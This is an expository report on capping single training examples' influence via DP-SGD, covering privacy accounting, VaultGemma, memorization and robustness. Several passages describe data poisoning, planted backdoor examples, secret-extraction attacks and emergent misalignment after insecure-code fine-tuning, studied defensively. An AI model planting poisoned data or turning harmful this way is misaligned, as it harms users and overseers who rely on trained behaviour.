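# Limiting the influence of single training examples: privacy, poisoning, memorization, stable values and rare norms

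## What it means for one training example to influence a model

Limiting the influence of single training examples means keeping a trained model from depending too heavily on any one piece of its data. Researchers first developed this approach for privacy, because if one person's record can hardly change a model, nobody can learn much about that person by studying the model. The limit is also relevant to the deliberate corruption of training data, the word-for-word reproduction of training text (memorization), and the loss of a model's values during further training. The drawback is that the model may fail to learn worthwhile things that appear in only a few examples.

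A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the function; a small model has about a billion. The *loss* on an example measures how badly the model predicts it, and is high when the model gives low probability to the words that follow. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry per parameter, which shows how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient. Each step normally uses the average gradient over a *batch* of examples.

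Developers train models in stages. *Pretraining* uses a huge body of general text; the dataset for Google's VaultGemma holds 13 trillion tokens, or word pieces (*VaultGemma*, 2025). *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set, such as instructions paired with good answers. *Preference training* then uses people's ratings or comparisons of the model's answers to make it more likely to give the kinds they prefer. These raters follow guidelines but still disagree, and *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) raises the possibility that models also absorb the raters' political and ethical opinions.

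### With the example and without it

Influence is a counterfactual notion. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), ask how a model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point". To answer exactly, one trains on the full dataset D, trains again on D without the example z, and compares the two models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the difference as

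Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z)),

where θ(D) stands for the parameters that training on D produces, and m is a measurement of whatever one cares about, such as the loss on a test question. Per-example influence, in this report's sense, is that difference, or the corresponding one when another example takes z's place.

Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every example, so researchers estimate. The simplest estimate comes from following a single training step. Suppose the step uses only example z and has step size η. The parameters move from θ to θ − η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. If the step is small, the loss on some other example z′ then falls by about

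η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′).

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.01 and the gradient for z is (3, 4). If the gradient for z′ is (4, 3), the inner product is 24 and the loss on z′ falls by about 0.24. If it is (−4, 3), the product is zero and the loss on z′ barely changes. If it is (−3, −4), the product is −25 and the loss on z′ rises by about 0.25. TracIn, the method Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up these products over all the steps that used z, dividing by the batch size where a step used many examples. On a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

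Self-influence is the case where z and z′ are the same example. The inner product of a gradient with itself is its length squared, so an example with a gradient ten times as long has a hundred times the effect on its own loss. High self-influence marks outliers, such as mislabelled examples. When Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in a standard training set and ranked all the images by self-influence, the top fifth contained more than 80% of the mislabelled ones. *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) formally defines memorization as the counterfactual version of self-influence, which is how much better a model does on an example for having trained on it.

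The formula also shows why it makes sense to cap gradient length. If each example's contribution to a batch of b examples is capped at length C, one example can move the parameters by at most ηC/b in that step. It can therefore change the loss on any example, including itself, by at most about ηC/b times the length of the affected example's gradient.

### Comparing two distributions

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. A single comparison with and without z therefore mixes the effect of z with the effect of this randomness, which can be large. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier under two data orders that differed only in which of two images of the same class came first. According to their poster, one of these images had a TracIn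 score of 9.86 when it came early and 3.87 when it came later.

Fixing the random seed does not isolate the effect of removing one example. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain, the removal can shift the step at which other examples appear, and training is chaotic enough that this shift can produce a quite different model. A meaningful comparison is between the distribution of models that training on D might produce and the distribution that training without z might produce.

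A difference in averages summarizes that comparison poorly. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but a developer who will retrain once should care more about the first example, while one who will train many times and keep the best model should care more about the second.

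*f-influence* measures an example's influence with a hypothesis test. An observer sees some score from one trained model and must guess whether its training data included the example. The observer can miss an example that was there or report one that was not, and f-influence is the curve that gives the lowest possible rate of one error for each rate of the other. Because training consists of very many small steps, this curve approaches the one for telling apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres are a distance μ apart, so the single number μ describes the influence. If the observer accepts false alarms in 5% of the runs that left the example out, they can detect an example with μ = 0.1 in about 6% of the runs that included it, barely better than chance. With μ = 1 the figure is 26%, and with μ = 3 it is 91%.

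Privacy researchers already used this test. *Differential privacy* (DP) is, roughly, a guarantee that the observer's task stays hard, and auditors check it by attempting that task themselves. f-influence describes a particular example in a particular dataset, while DP has to hold for every dataset and every example that could be in it.

Looking at the whole distribution can also reveal influential examples that an average misses. Panda and colleagues added biased texts about a politician to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. One text was a wistful, slightly cynical childhood story. A method that averages gradient similarity over training did not place it among the most influential examples, but f-influence ranked it in the top tenth because its gradient aligned strongly with those of the biased test answers at a few points in training.

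### What one wild value does to an average

Statisticians studied the effect of single observations long before neural networks existed. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace influence analysis to robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some data are bad. A central concept in that field is the *breakdown point*, the share of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Ordinary least-squares regression, which minimizes the mean of the squared errors, has a breakdown point of zero because one bad point is enough. Minimizing the median of the squared errors instead raises the breakdown point to 50%, the highest value possible.

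The calculation below shows the difference using nine readings, the whole numbers from 6 to 14, with some of the largest corrupted. The clipped mean replaces any reading above 20 with 20, and any below 0 with 0, before averaging.

| Readings | Mean | Median | Clipped mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One becomes 1,000 | 119.6 | 10 | 10.7 |
| One becomes 1,000,000 | 111,119.6 | 10 | 10.7 |
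| Four become 1,000 | 448.9 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Five become 1,000 | 558.9 | 1,000 | 14.4 |

A single wild value can move the mean by any amount. Up to four wild values have little effect on the median, but a fifth can move it by any amount. A wild value always shifts the clipped mean a little, but no single reading can shift it by more than 20/9, or about 2.2, however large that reading is.

A training step averages the gradients in a batch, so one large enough gradient can move the result any distance. Even with about 518,000 examples per batch, as in VaultGemma's training, a plain average has a breakdown point of zero. Limiting the length of each gradient before averaging bounds how far one example can move the step, but like the clipped mean, it can distort the result when an extreme value is correct. If the ninth reading really is 40, the correct mean is 12.9, but the clipped mean is still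 10.7.

### Distinctions that matter for a limit

Influence on a model's parameters differs from influence on its behaviour. An example can shift many parameters without any effect a user would notice, while a small shift can greatly affect how the model answers one kind of question. A DP guarantee covers the parameters and anything later computed from them. Attribution methods are used to find the examples behind a particular behaviour, with mixed success. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code (emergent misalignment). The gradients of the insecure examples aligned with those of the later harmful answers closely enough to distinguish the insecure examples from similar secure code, with an AUC of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

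Removing the examples most relevant to a behavior may not change it much. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions, which adjust the gradient product for the curvature of the loss, to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four open models, deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting their answers had a strong effect. First-order estimates predict the effect of one small training step reasonably well, but they are much less reliable for predicting what a finished model will do.

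Part of that gap is the difference between a single training step and a whole run. A cap on gradient length limits an example's direct effect at one step. But that step changes the parameters, and therefore the gradients of every later example, so the original effect may fade or grow. A limit on the whole run has to account for these later effects and for every time training uses the example again. In the hypothesis-testing framework, an influence of μ at each step adds up to at most μ√k after k steps. An example with a negligible influence of μ = 0.01 per step could therefore reach μ = 1 after 10,000 steps.

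An estimate that one example barely affects on average can also be very sensitive in the worst case. The median looked very safe in the table only because the honest readings lay close together. With four readings of 0 and five of 20, changing one 20 to a 0 drops the median from 20 to 0, while the clipped mean moves by the usual 2.2. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (2013) warns that robust estimates, which statisticians design for data near some ideal distribution, can be extremely sensitive in the worst case. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) adds that privacy must also hide ordinary data points, whereas robustness only has to resist outliers. The worst case is the right standard against an attacker, who will look for it, but it is pessimistic for ordinary data, and this pessimism accounts for much of the accuracy lost in protecting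 privacy.

Limiting the influence of one example does not limit the influence of a group. If a dataset holds several near-copies of a text, deleting one probably changes nothing, as Garima and colleagues note, but the copies together may affect the model a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Any guarantee therefore depends on its *unit of protection*, meaning what counts as one example, which may be a sequence of tokens, a document, a comparison between two answers, or everything that one person supplied.

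VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to a unit of one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document may fill several sequences, and short ones may share a sequence. The sampling procedure could also draw the same document up to seven times, with each repeated sequence counting as a separate unit. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a whole document, or for a fact that appears in many documents. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) recommend protecting everything one user contributed wherever possible. They acknowledge that in practice this means protecting a user account, since data rarely carry a reliable label for each real person. The guarantee weakens gradually for someone with more than one account. They calculate that with two accounts, the privacy budget ε, which is smaller when the limit is tighter, might rise from 1 to 2, "but it would not go to ∞".

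### One claim, three premises

The claim that one limit on per-example influence could serve privacy, security and the stability of a model's values depends on three premises.

1. Several failures of trained models come from single examples with outsized effect.
2. A cap on each example's effect limits those failures.
3. The cap costs little that anyone wants to keep.

No author appears to defend all three premises together. Strobel and Shokri come closest in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), where they observe that privacy and resistance to corrupted data are both forms of insensitivity to changes in the training set. They express "cautious optimism" about pursuing the two together, but note that differential privacy concerns the worst change to a single input, while robustness concerns restricted changes to groups of inputs. They also reject anything like the third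 premise, arguing that privacy conflicts with fairness because small groups depend more on memorization and so lose more accuracy under private training.

Otherwise the parts of the claim come from separate literatures. Statisticians have worked on the link between robustness and privacy since a 2009 paper by Dwork and Lei. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (Avella-Medina, 2019) showed how to add randomness to a class of robust estimators so that they are also private. Work on keeping a model's values intact has mostly taken other approaches. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five defences that act during fine-tuning, including mixing in ordinary training examples and penalizing drift from a safe reference model. None caps the effect of single examples. A forum post, *Is AI Safety dropping the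 ball on privacy?*, criticizes people in AI safety for generally paying little attention to privacy.

The third premise looks the weakest because self-influence is high both for a mislabelled image and for the only good example of a rare case, as nothing else in the data supports either. Usynin and colleagues, following the theorist Vitaly Feldman, hold that the two are statistically indistinguishable during training. A cap on gradient length reduces the influence of both, although the mislabelled image is worthless and the rare example may be the model's only guide to similar cases.

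## How clipping and noise cap an example's influence

The standard way to cap an example's influence is *DP-SGD* (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) traces the method to a 2013 paper by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, and credits *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) with making it practical for neural networks.

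### One training step

A step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

1. The program puts each example in the batch independently, with a small probability q. The size of the batch therefore varies around an expected value B.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for every example in the batch, where ordinary training computes only the average.
3. It multiplies each gradient by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. Gradients shorter than C stay as they are, and longer ones keep their direction but shrink to length C.
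4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds a random number to every entry of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the *noise multiplier*.
6. It divides by B and uses the result to update the parameters, either directly or through a more elaborate rule such as Adam.

The noise is proportional to C because C is the most that one example can add to the sum. To tell whether the noisy sum includes example z, an observer must distinguish two bell curves with standard deviation σC and centres at most C apart. The centres are therefore at most 1/σ standard deviations apart, and 1/σ is the μ of the hypothesis test described earlier. Halving C halves both the noise and the most an example can contribute, so the guarantee depends on σ and not on C. C determines how much clipping shortens long gradients.

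Many programs shuffle the data and work through it in batches of fixed size instead of sampling each batch at random. In *JAX-Privacy*, a paper on Google's software library for private training, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) note that this barely affects accuracy but invalidates a privacy guarantee calculated for random sampling. They also warn that such mistakes are hard to notice, because a faulty privacy mechanism usually makes the model train better.

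### Clipping the batch or clipping each example

Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but only after averaging them over the batch. This prevents a sudden large jump in the parameters but doesn't limit one example's share of the step. Suppose four examples have gradients that point the same way, with lengths 0.5, 1, 2 and 40, and let C = 1.

| Original length | Share of the update, batch clipping | Length after per-example clipping | Share of the update, per-example clipping |
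|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 2% | 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 5% | 1 | 29% |
| 40 | 92% | 1 | 29% |

Batch clipping shrinks the average gradient from 10.9 to 1 and shrinks every example's contribution by the same factor, so the longest gradient still makes up 92% of the average. If that gradient's length grew to 4,000, its share would rise to 99.9% under batch clipping but stay at 29% under per-example clipping.

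The difference is larger when the long gradient points the opposite way. Without it, the other three gradients produce a batch-clipped step of +1. With it, the average is −9.1, which clips to −1, so one example has reversed the step without making it smaller. Under per-example clipping, the sum only falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the step keeps its direction. In general, one example can change a batch-clipped average by up to 2C however large the batch is, but it can change a per-example-clipped average by only C/B. For a batch of 518,000, the first limit is about a million times the second, so hiding an example under batch clipping would take about a million times as much noise.

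Per-example clipping also affects ordinary examples. In the table, it makes the gradients of length 1 and length 2 equally long, though neither is an outlier. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) use a clipping length that shortens most gradients, as earlier work recommended. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) studies a variant that rescales every gradient to the same length. Only the direction of an example's gradient then affects the step, so a badly predicted text counts no more than a well predicted one.

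### What the guarantee means for one person

A training algorithm A is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. The inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so it limits how much adding the unit can raise or lower an outcome's probability. For example, suppose the outcome is that the finished model completes a particular sentence with Ana's phone number. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If this outcome has probability 0.001 when the model is trained without Ana's record, it has probability at most about 0.0074 + δ when her record is included.

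Some definitions of "differ in one unit" compare a dataset with the same dataset minus one unit, while others swap one unit for another. A swap amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so the same ε can give a weaker guarantee under the removal definition.

The guarantee also limits what anyone can infer about whether Ana's record was in the data. If we ignore δ, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the model can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^ε. An observer who starts at 50% can reach at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.3% for ε = 5. One who starts at 1% can reach about 7% for ε = 2. These limits hold even if the observer knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. But a proof with ε = 5 does not by itself rule out an observer becoming almost certain about whether one person's record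 was included.

The δ term allows for rare failures that the factor e^ε does not cover. An algorithm that published the whole dataset with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition. Developers therefore keep δ small, typically around one divided by the number of units in the data.

DP does not prevent inferences about a person that could be made without their record. If a model trained on medical records shows that a drug often causes insomnia, someone who knows that Ana takes the drug may guess that she sleeps badly, whether or not her record was in the training data.

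### Adding up the steps

A training run takes thousands of noisy steps, and each one reveals a little. For an outcome o, the *privacy loss* is

L(o) = ln( Pr[o given D] / Pr[o given D′] ).

The losses of successive steps add up, because probabilities multiply and logarithms turn products into sums. But adding the worst loss at every step would greatly overestimate the total. The noise makes the example look present at some steps and absent at others, so much of the evidence cancels.

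Abadi and colleagues' *moments accountant* uses this cancellation. For a chosen number λ, it bounds α(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)] at each step, where E is the average over the noise. *DP-MAC* (2019) explains that these bounds add up over the run when each step uses fresh noise. Using the total as α(λ) gives a guarantee for any ε with δ = e^(α(λ) − λε), and λ is chosen to make that guarantee as strong as possible.

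Without random sampling, the bound for one step is λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one step gives ε ≈ 1.2, and 16 steps give ε ≈ 5.3. Multiplying the one-step ε by 16 would give almost 20.

Sampling reduces the privacy loss further, since the observer does not know which steps used the example. In the simplest case, with δ = 0, if a step is ε-private when it uses every example, it is ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))-private when it includes each example with probability q. For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the privacy parameter falls from 1 to about 0.017.

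Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After 100 passes through the data, or 10,000 steps, the best earlier accounting method gave ε = 9.34 and theirs gave 1.26. After 400 passes, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. The training and noise were the same for both methods, so the improvement comes entirely from better accounting. Newer methods compute the full distribution of the summed loss numerically, which tightens the bound on ε further.

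The accounting also solves a problem raised in the previous section, that a small change at one step alters the gradients of all later examples. Suppose two runs, one with example z and one without, have reached the same parameters. Every other example has the same gradient in both runs, so the next step can differ only by z's clipped gradient, which the noise obscures. The rule for adding up steps uses only this comparison, made for whatever parameters the earlier steps produced. Example z can affect other examples' gradients only through those noisy parameters, and the accounting for the earlier steps already covers that effect.

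Jagielski and colleagues tested how much a training run leaks by attacking it. They trained hundreds of models with and without planted examples and measured how reliably a test could tell the two groups apart. For a small network trained on shopping records, where ε was proven to be at most 4, their best attack showed that it was at least 0.46. Theorists had already lowered the proven upper bound by a factor of more than 1,000 from the simplest analysis. Across the experiments, that bound was only roughly ten times the lower bound from the attacks, so no comparable improvement remains.

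### From one unit to several

Suppose a person supplied k units. One can get from the full dataset D₀ to the dataset without them, D_k, by removing one unit at a time. Write P₀, P₁, …, P_k for the probability of some outcome under each dataset in this chain. Applying the definition twice gives

P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ ≤ e^ε (e^ε P₂ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) P₂ + (1 + e^ε) δ.

Continuing to the end of the chain gives

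P₀ ≤ e^(kε) P_k + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is *group privacy*. The ε for the group is k times as large, while δ grows exponentially. Applied to the guarantee of VaultGemma, which covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Sequences changed together | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
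| 13 | 26 | 3.4 |

For 13 sequences, δ is above 1, so the proof guarantees nothing. In practice it becomes uninformative well before that. VaultGemma's sampling could draw the same document seven times, and for seven sequences the permitted factor e^ε is already 1.2 million. An accountant that analyses the group directly can give tighter bounds than this general formula, but the protection still weakens quickly as the group grows. The same formula limits the combined effect of several poisoned examples.

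### Clipping without noise

Clipping alone caps each example's direct contribution to each step, but it gives no differential privacy for any ε. Suppose a model has one parameter, and its loss has minima at −1 and +1 with a peak between them at 0. Without example z, the parameter is at −0.01, and further training takes it to −1. With z, whose contribution is clipped to 0.02, the parameter moves to +0.01, and further training takes it to +1. The final difference is 2, a hundred times z's clipped contribution, and anyone who sees the final parameter can tell whether z was used.

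With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added at that step, the parameter lands on the right-hand side of the ridge in 46% of runs without z and 54% with z. The example can still determine where a particular run ends, but it hardly changes the probability of ending on either side, so an observer can infer little about z from the final parameter.

Jagielski and colleagues showed that clipping alone can defeat familiar attacks and still leave a model open to an attacker who plans for it. They tested small networks that distinguish pictures of T-shirts from pictures of trousers. With clipping, no noise and fixed starting parameters, they could tell perfectly which models had trained on a single planted example. They had designed the example to push the model in a direction where ordinary gradients vary little, so even its clipped gradient was detectable. A conventional backdoor attack depends on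 large gradients, and it left hardly any detectable trace under clipping. Random starting parameters also made the planted example much harder to detect, although no theorem guarantees this effect.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four open models of one to two billion parameters on data containing planted email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then tried to recover each secret by prompting the models with the text that came before it. For Llama-3.2-1B, clipping cut the share of secrets recovered after ten repetitions from 64% to nearly zero, but after 50 repetitions the researchers recovered all of them despite clipping. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised the share recovered after 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%. When the researchers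 added noise for a guarantee of ε = 5, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts.

That result is much better than the proof guarantees, since group privacy turns ε = 5 into ε = 250 for a secret repeated 50 times. Part of it may come from the models learning less overall. On a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding noise lowered Llama's accuracy from 81% to 47% and Gemma-2-2B's from 86% to 74%. All the runs for a model used the same learning rate (the step size η), so accuracy might have fallen less with a rate chosen for noisy training.

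### VaultGemma

The largest test of the full method is *VaultGemma*, a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD and released in 2025. Its guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, spread over 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip processed 64 groups of four sequences before every update. To keep the batch size fixed, the team padded small batches with blanks and truncated large ones, and it used a privacy accounting method that allows for these changes.

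If 13 trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences, each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch and would have entered about four batches over the run. This low chance of selection makes ε = 2 possible with so little noise.

The team compared the result with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

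| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now yields models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is fair for the science questions but generous for HellaSwag, where VaultGemma trails GPT-2 by almost nine points. It trails Gemma 3 by 3 points on social situations, 22 on HellaSwag, and even more on factual recall. In return, the team detected no memorized training text in VaultGemma's output.

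### Why private training needs huge batches

DP-SGD adds noise once per step, however many examples the step uses. Dividing by the batch size B gives the noise in each gradient entry a standard deviation of σC/B, so doubling B halves the noise if σ stays the same. McKenna and colleagues call σ/B the *noise-batch ratio* and find that it is a better predictor than σ of how well a model learns.

In VaultGemma's training, the noise has a billion entries, each with standard deviation 0.614C, so its total length is about 0.614C × √1,000,000,000, or 19,400C. The sum of 518,000 clipped gradients can be up to 518,000C long if they all point in the same direction, and is far shorter if they mostly point in different directions. With a batch of 1,000, the same noise would be 19 times as long as even a perfectly aligned sum. Training can still work with that much noise, because the noise points in a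 new random direction at each step while the useful signal accumulates, but progress is slow.

Without DP, a model learns about as much from 1,000 steps with batches of 1,000 as from 10 steps with batches of 100,000, provided the batches are not too large. With DP, it learns less from the longer schedule at the same σ, because independent noise accumulates with the square root of the number of steps. The longer schedule therefore adds ten times as much noise to the same million gradients.

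Larger batches help only up to a point, because they raise the probability q that a given example takes part in a step. Beyond some batch size B, the privacy accounting requires σ to grow nearly as fast as B. More data or a larger ε raises that size, which is why the scaling laws treat privacy, data and computation as budgets that have to grow together.

To measure these trade-offs, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They used batches of 1,024 in all runs and calculated the effect of larger batches, assuming that batch size matters mainly through the noise-batch ratio. For a training budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. The smaller model leaves more computation for processing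 examples. At ε between 1 and 10, a good private run typically uses 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20. VaultGemma's run works out at about 53,000.

Extra computation eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations, and the best model at that point has 114 million parameters. Relaxing the guarantee to ε = 1,000 leaves no meaningful protection against someone checking whether a record was used, yet the best ratio of tokens to parameters still looks more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for training without noise.

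Noise also makes large models harder to tune. Developers often choose a learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one. Wang and colleagues show that the usual rule for this transfer fails under DP. They measure the size of an update by the most it can stretch a layer's input. By this measure, noise grows with the square root of the layer's width while the clipped signal stays the same size. Making every layer four times as wide therefore halves the ratio of signal to noise. They correct this by adjusting the small model's noise and clipping until each layer has the same ratio as in the large model. With this correction, learning rates transferred successfully between widths in image models and in GPT-2.

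### The cost of computing each gradient's length

Ordinary training doesn't need a separate gradient for each example, because the hardware adds the gradients together as it computes them. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes up about 4 gigabytes at normal precision, so 1,000 would take up about 4 terabytes.

But clipping only requires each gradient's length, and in 2015 Ian Goodfellow showed how to compute it efficiently for simple layers. In such a layer, an example's gradient contains the product of every entry of the layer's input a with every entry of the error signal e at its output, so its length is ‖a‖ × ‖e‖. The program then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/‖g‖) and computes the gradient of the sum of these adjusted losses in a second pass.

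Text complicates the calculation because a layer's gradient sums such products over all T tokens in the sequence. *Fast gradient clipping* builds each example's gradient for one layer at a time and then discards it. *Ghost clipping* avoids building it by using the identity

‖g‖² = Σ (a_s · a_t)(e_s · e_t),

where the sum runs over every pair of tokens s and t. This requires two tables of T² numbers for each example. At 1,024 tokens the tables hold about 2 million numbers, far fewer than the 16 million entries of a matrix as wide as VaultGemma's feedforward layers. At 100,000 tokens they hold 20 billion.

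Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, replace the exact gradient length with an estimate from about 32 random projections, so that memory grows in proportion to T. If the estimate is too low, the clipped gradient can still be longer than C. They find that accounting for this in the privacy analysis requires only slightly more noise. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on long texts, the method matched the accuracy of exact clipping, with up to 40% less memory and half the computation for the largest linear layer.

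*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that these shortcuts typically assume a gradient's squared length is the sum of the squared lengths for separate groups of parameters. This assumption fails when a model uses the same matrix to read words in and to write them out, as VaultGemma does. If each use contributes a gradient of (3, 0), the total is (6, 0), which has a squared length of 36, but the separate squares add up to only 18. A program that made this mistake would clip too little and overstate its privacy guarantee. *JAX-Privacy* processes complete gradients in small groups instead of using ghost clipping, partly because the correctness of ghost clipping is hard to verify.

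In McKenna and colleagues' speed tests of that library on a single graphics card, private training ran at 62% to 75% of normal speed for transformers, the usual design for language models, with at most about 100 million parameters. *Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching 90% of normal speed for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters by clipping each layer separately and computing its gradients only once. That test used four graphics cards, far too few to pretrain such a model in full.

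The noise is thus now a bigger obstacle to larger private models than clipping, because it requires huge batches and a lot of data. No larger language model pretrained entirely with DP appears to have come out since VaultGemma, which was still the main example in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk by Sinha (2026), one of its developers. Private fine-tuning has been done on larger models, and Google has used its library to fine-tune some with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. The privacy guarantee from fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data, so the model may still reveal whatever it memorized in pretraining.

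## Memorization of single texts

Researchers measure memorization in three main ways, and a cap on per-example influence limits each of them differently.

*Counterfactual memorization*, written mem(x), is how much better a model predicts a text x if it has trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* by training 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A document's score is the average share of its tokens predicted correctly by the models that trained on it, minus the average share for the models that did not. Among news articles, an announcement printed in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student scored 0.28, and a stock-options notice written from a template scored 0.04.

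*Extractable memorization* means that someone can prompt the model to output a text from its training data. Testers often prompt with the words that came just before the text there, which an outsider may not know.

*Membership inference* means trying to tell whether a text was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. It can succeed even if the model never outputs the text.

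### A proverb and a phone number

A model trained on thousands of copies of "a stitch in time saves nine" will complete the proverb from its first few words, so the proverb is extractable. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so the counterfactual memorization of that copy is about zero. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that, among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization (a correlation of −0.39). Extraction, by contrast, becomes easier with repetition.

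A model can show substantial counterfactual memorization of a private phone number that appears once in its training data, yet be unlikely to produce the whole number. Suppose seven of the digits are unknown, and a model that never trained on the number gives each correct digit a probability of 10%. Training on the number then narrows each digit to three equally likely candidates. The probability of each correct digit rises to 33%, but the chance of producing the whole number is only 1 in 3⁷, or 1 in 2,187.

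Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that such a model can exist and that even an attacker who inspects all its parameters can do no better. They also construct a model that outputs a secret after a special trigger, even though it predicts the original text as it would if it had never trained on that text. So neither measure limits the other. It is still unknown whether ordinary training ever produces a model like the one in the phone number example.

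In practice, too, a score that works well for membership inference can predict extraction poorly. In several models trained without privacy protections, Noor and colleagues could distinguish planted secrets from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96. When they used the same kind of score to predict which planted secrets they could extract, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. The model's loss on each secret predicted extraction somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.69.

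### What the cap guarantees

Counterfactual memorization and differential privacy both compare training with a text and training without it, so a limit on one implies a limit on the other. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 averages p when the model trains on a text and p′ when another text takes its place. If we ignore δ, DP requires p ≤ e^ε p′. Applied to the shortfall from a perfect score, it also requires 1 − p′ ≤ e^ε(1 − p). The gap between p and p′ is largest when both hold with equality, which gives

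mem(x) ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

Che and colleagues prove that the limit cannot be lowered in general. It is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 but 0.76 at ε = 2, which would allow a score to rise from 12% to 88%.

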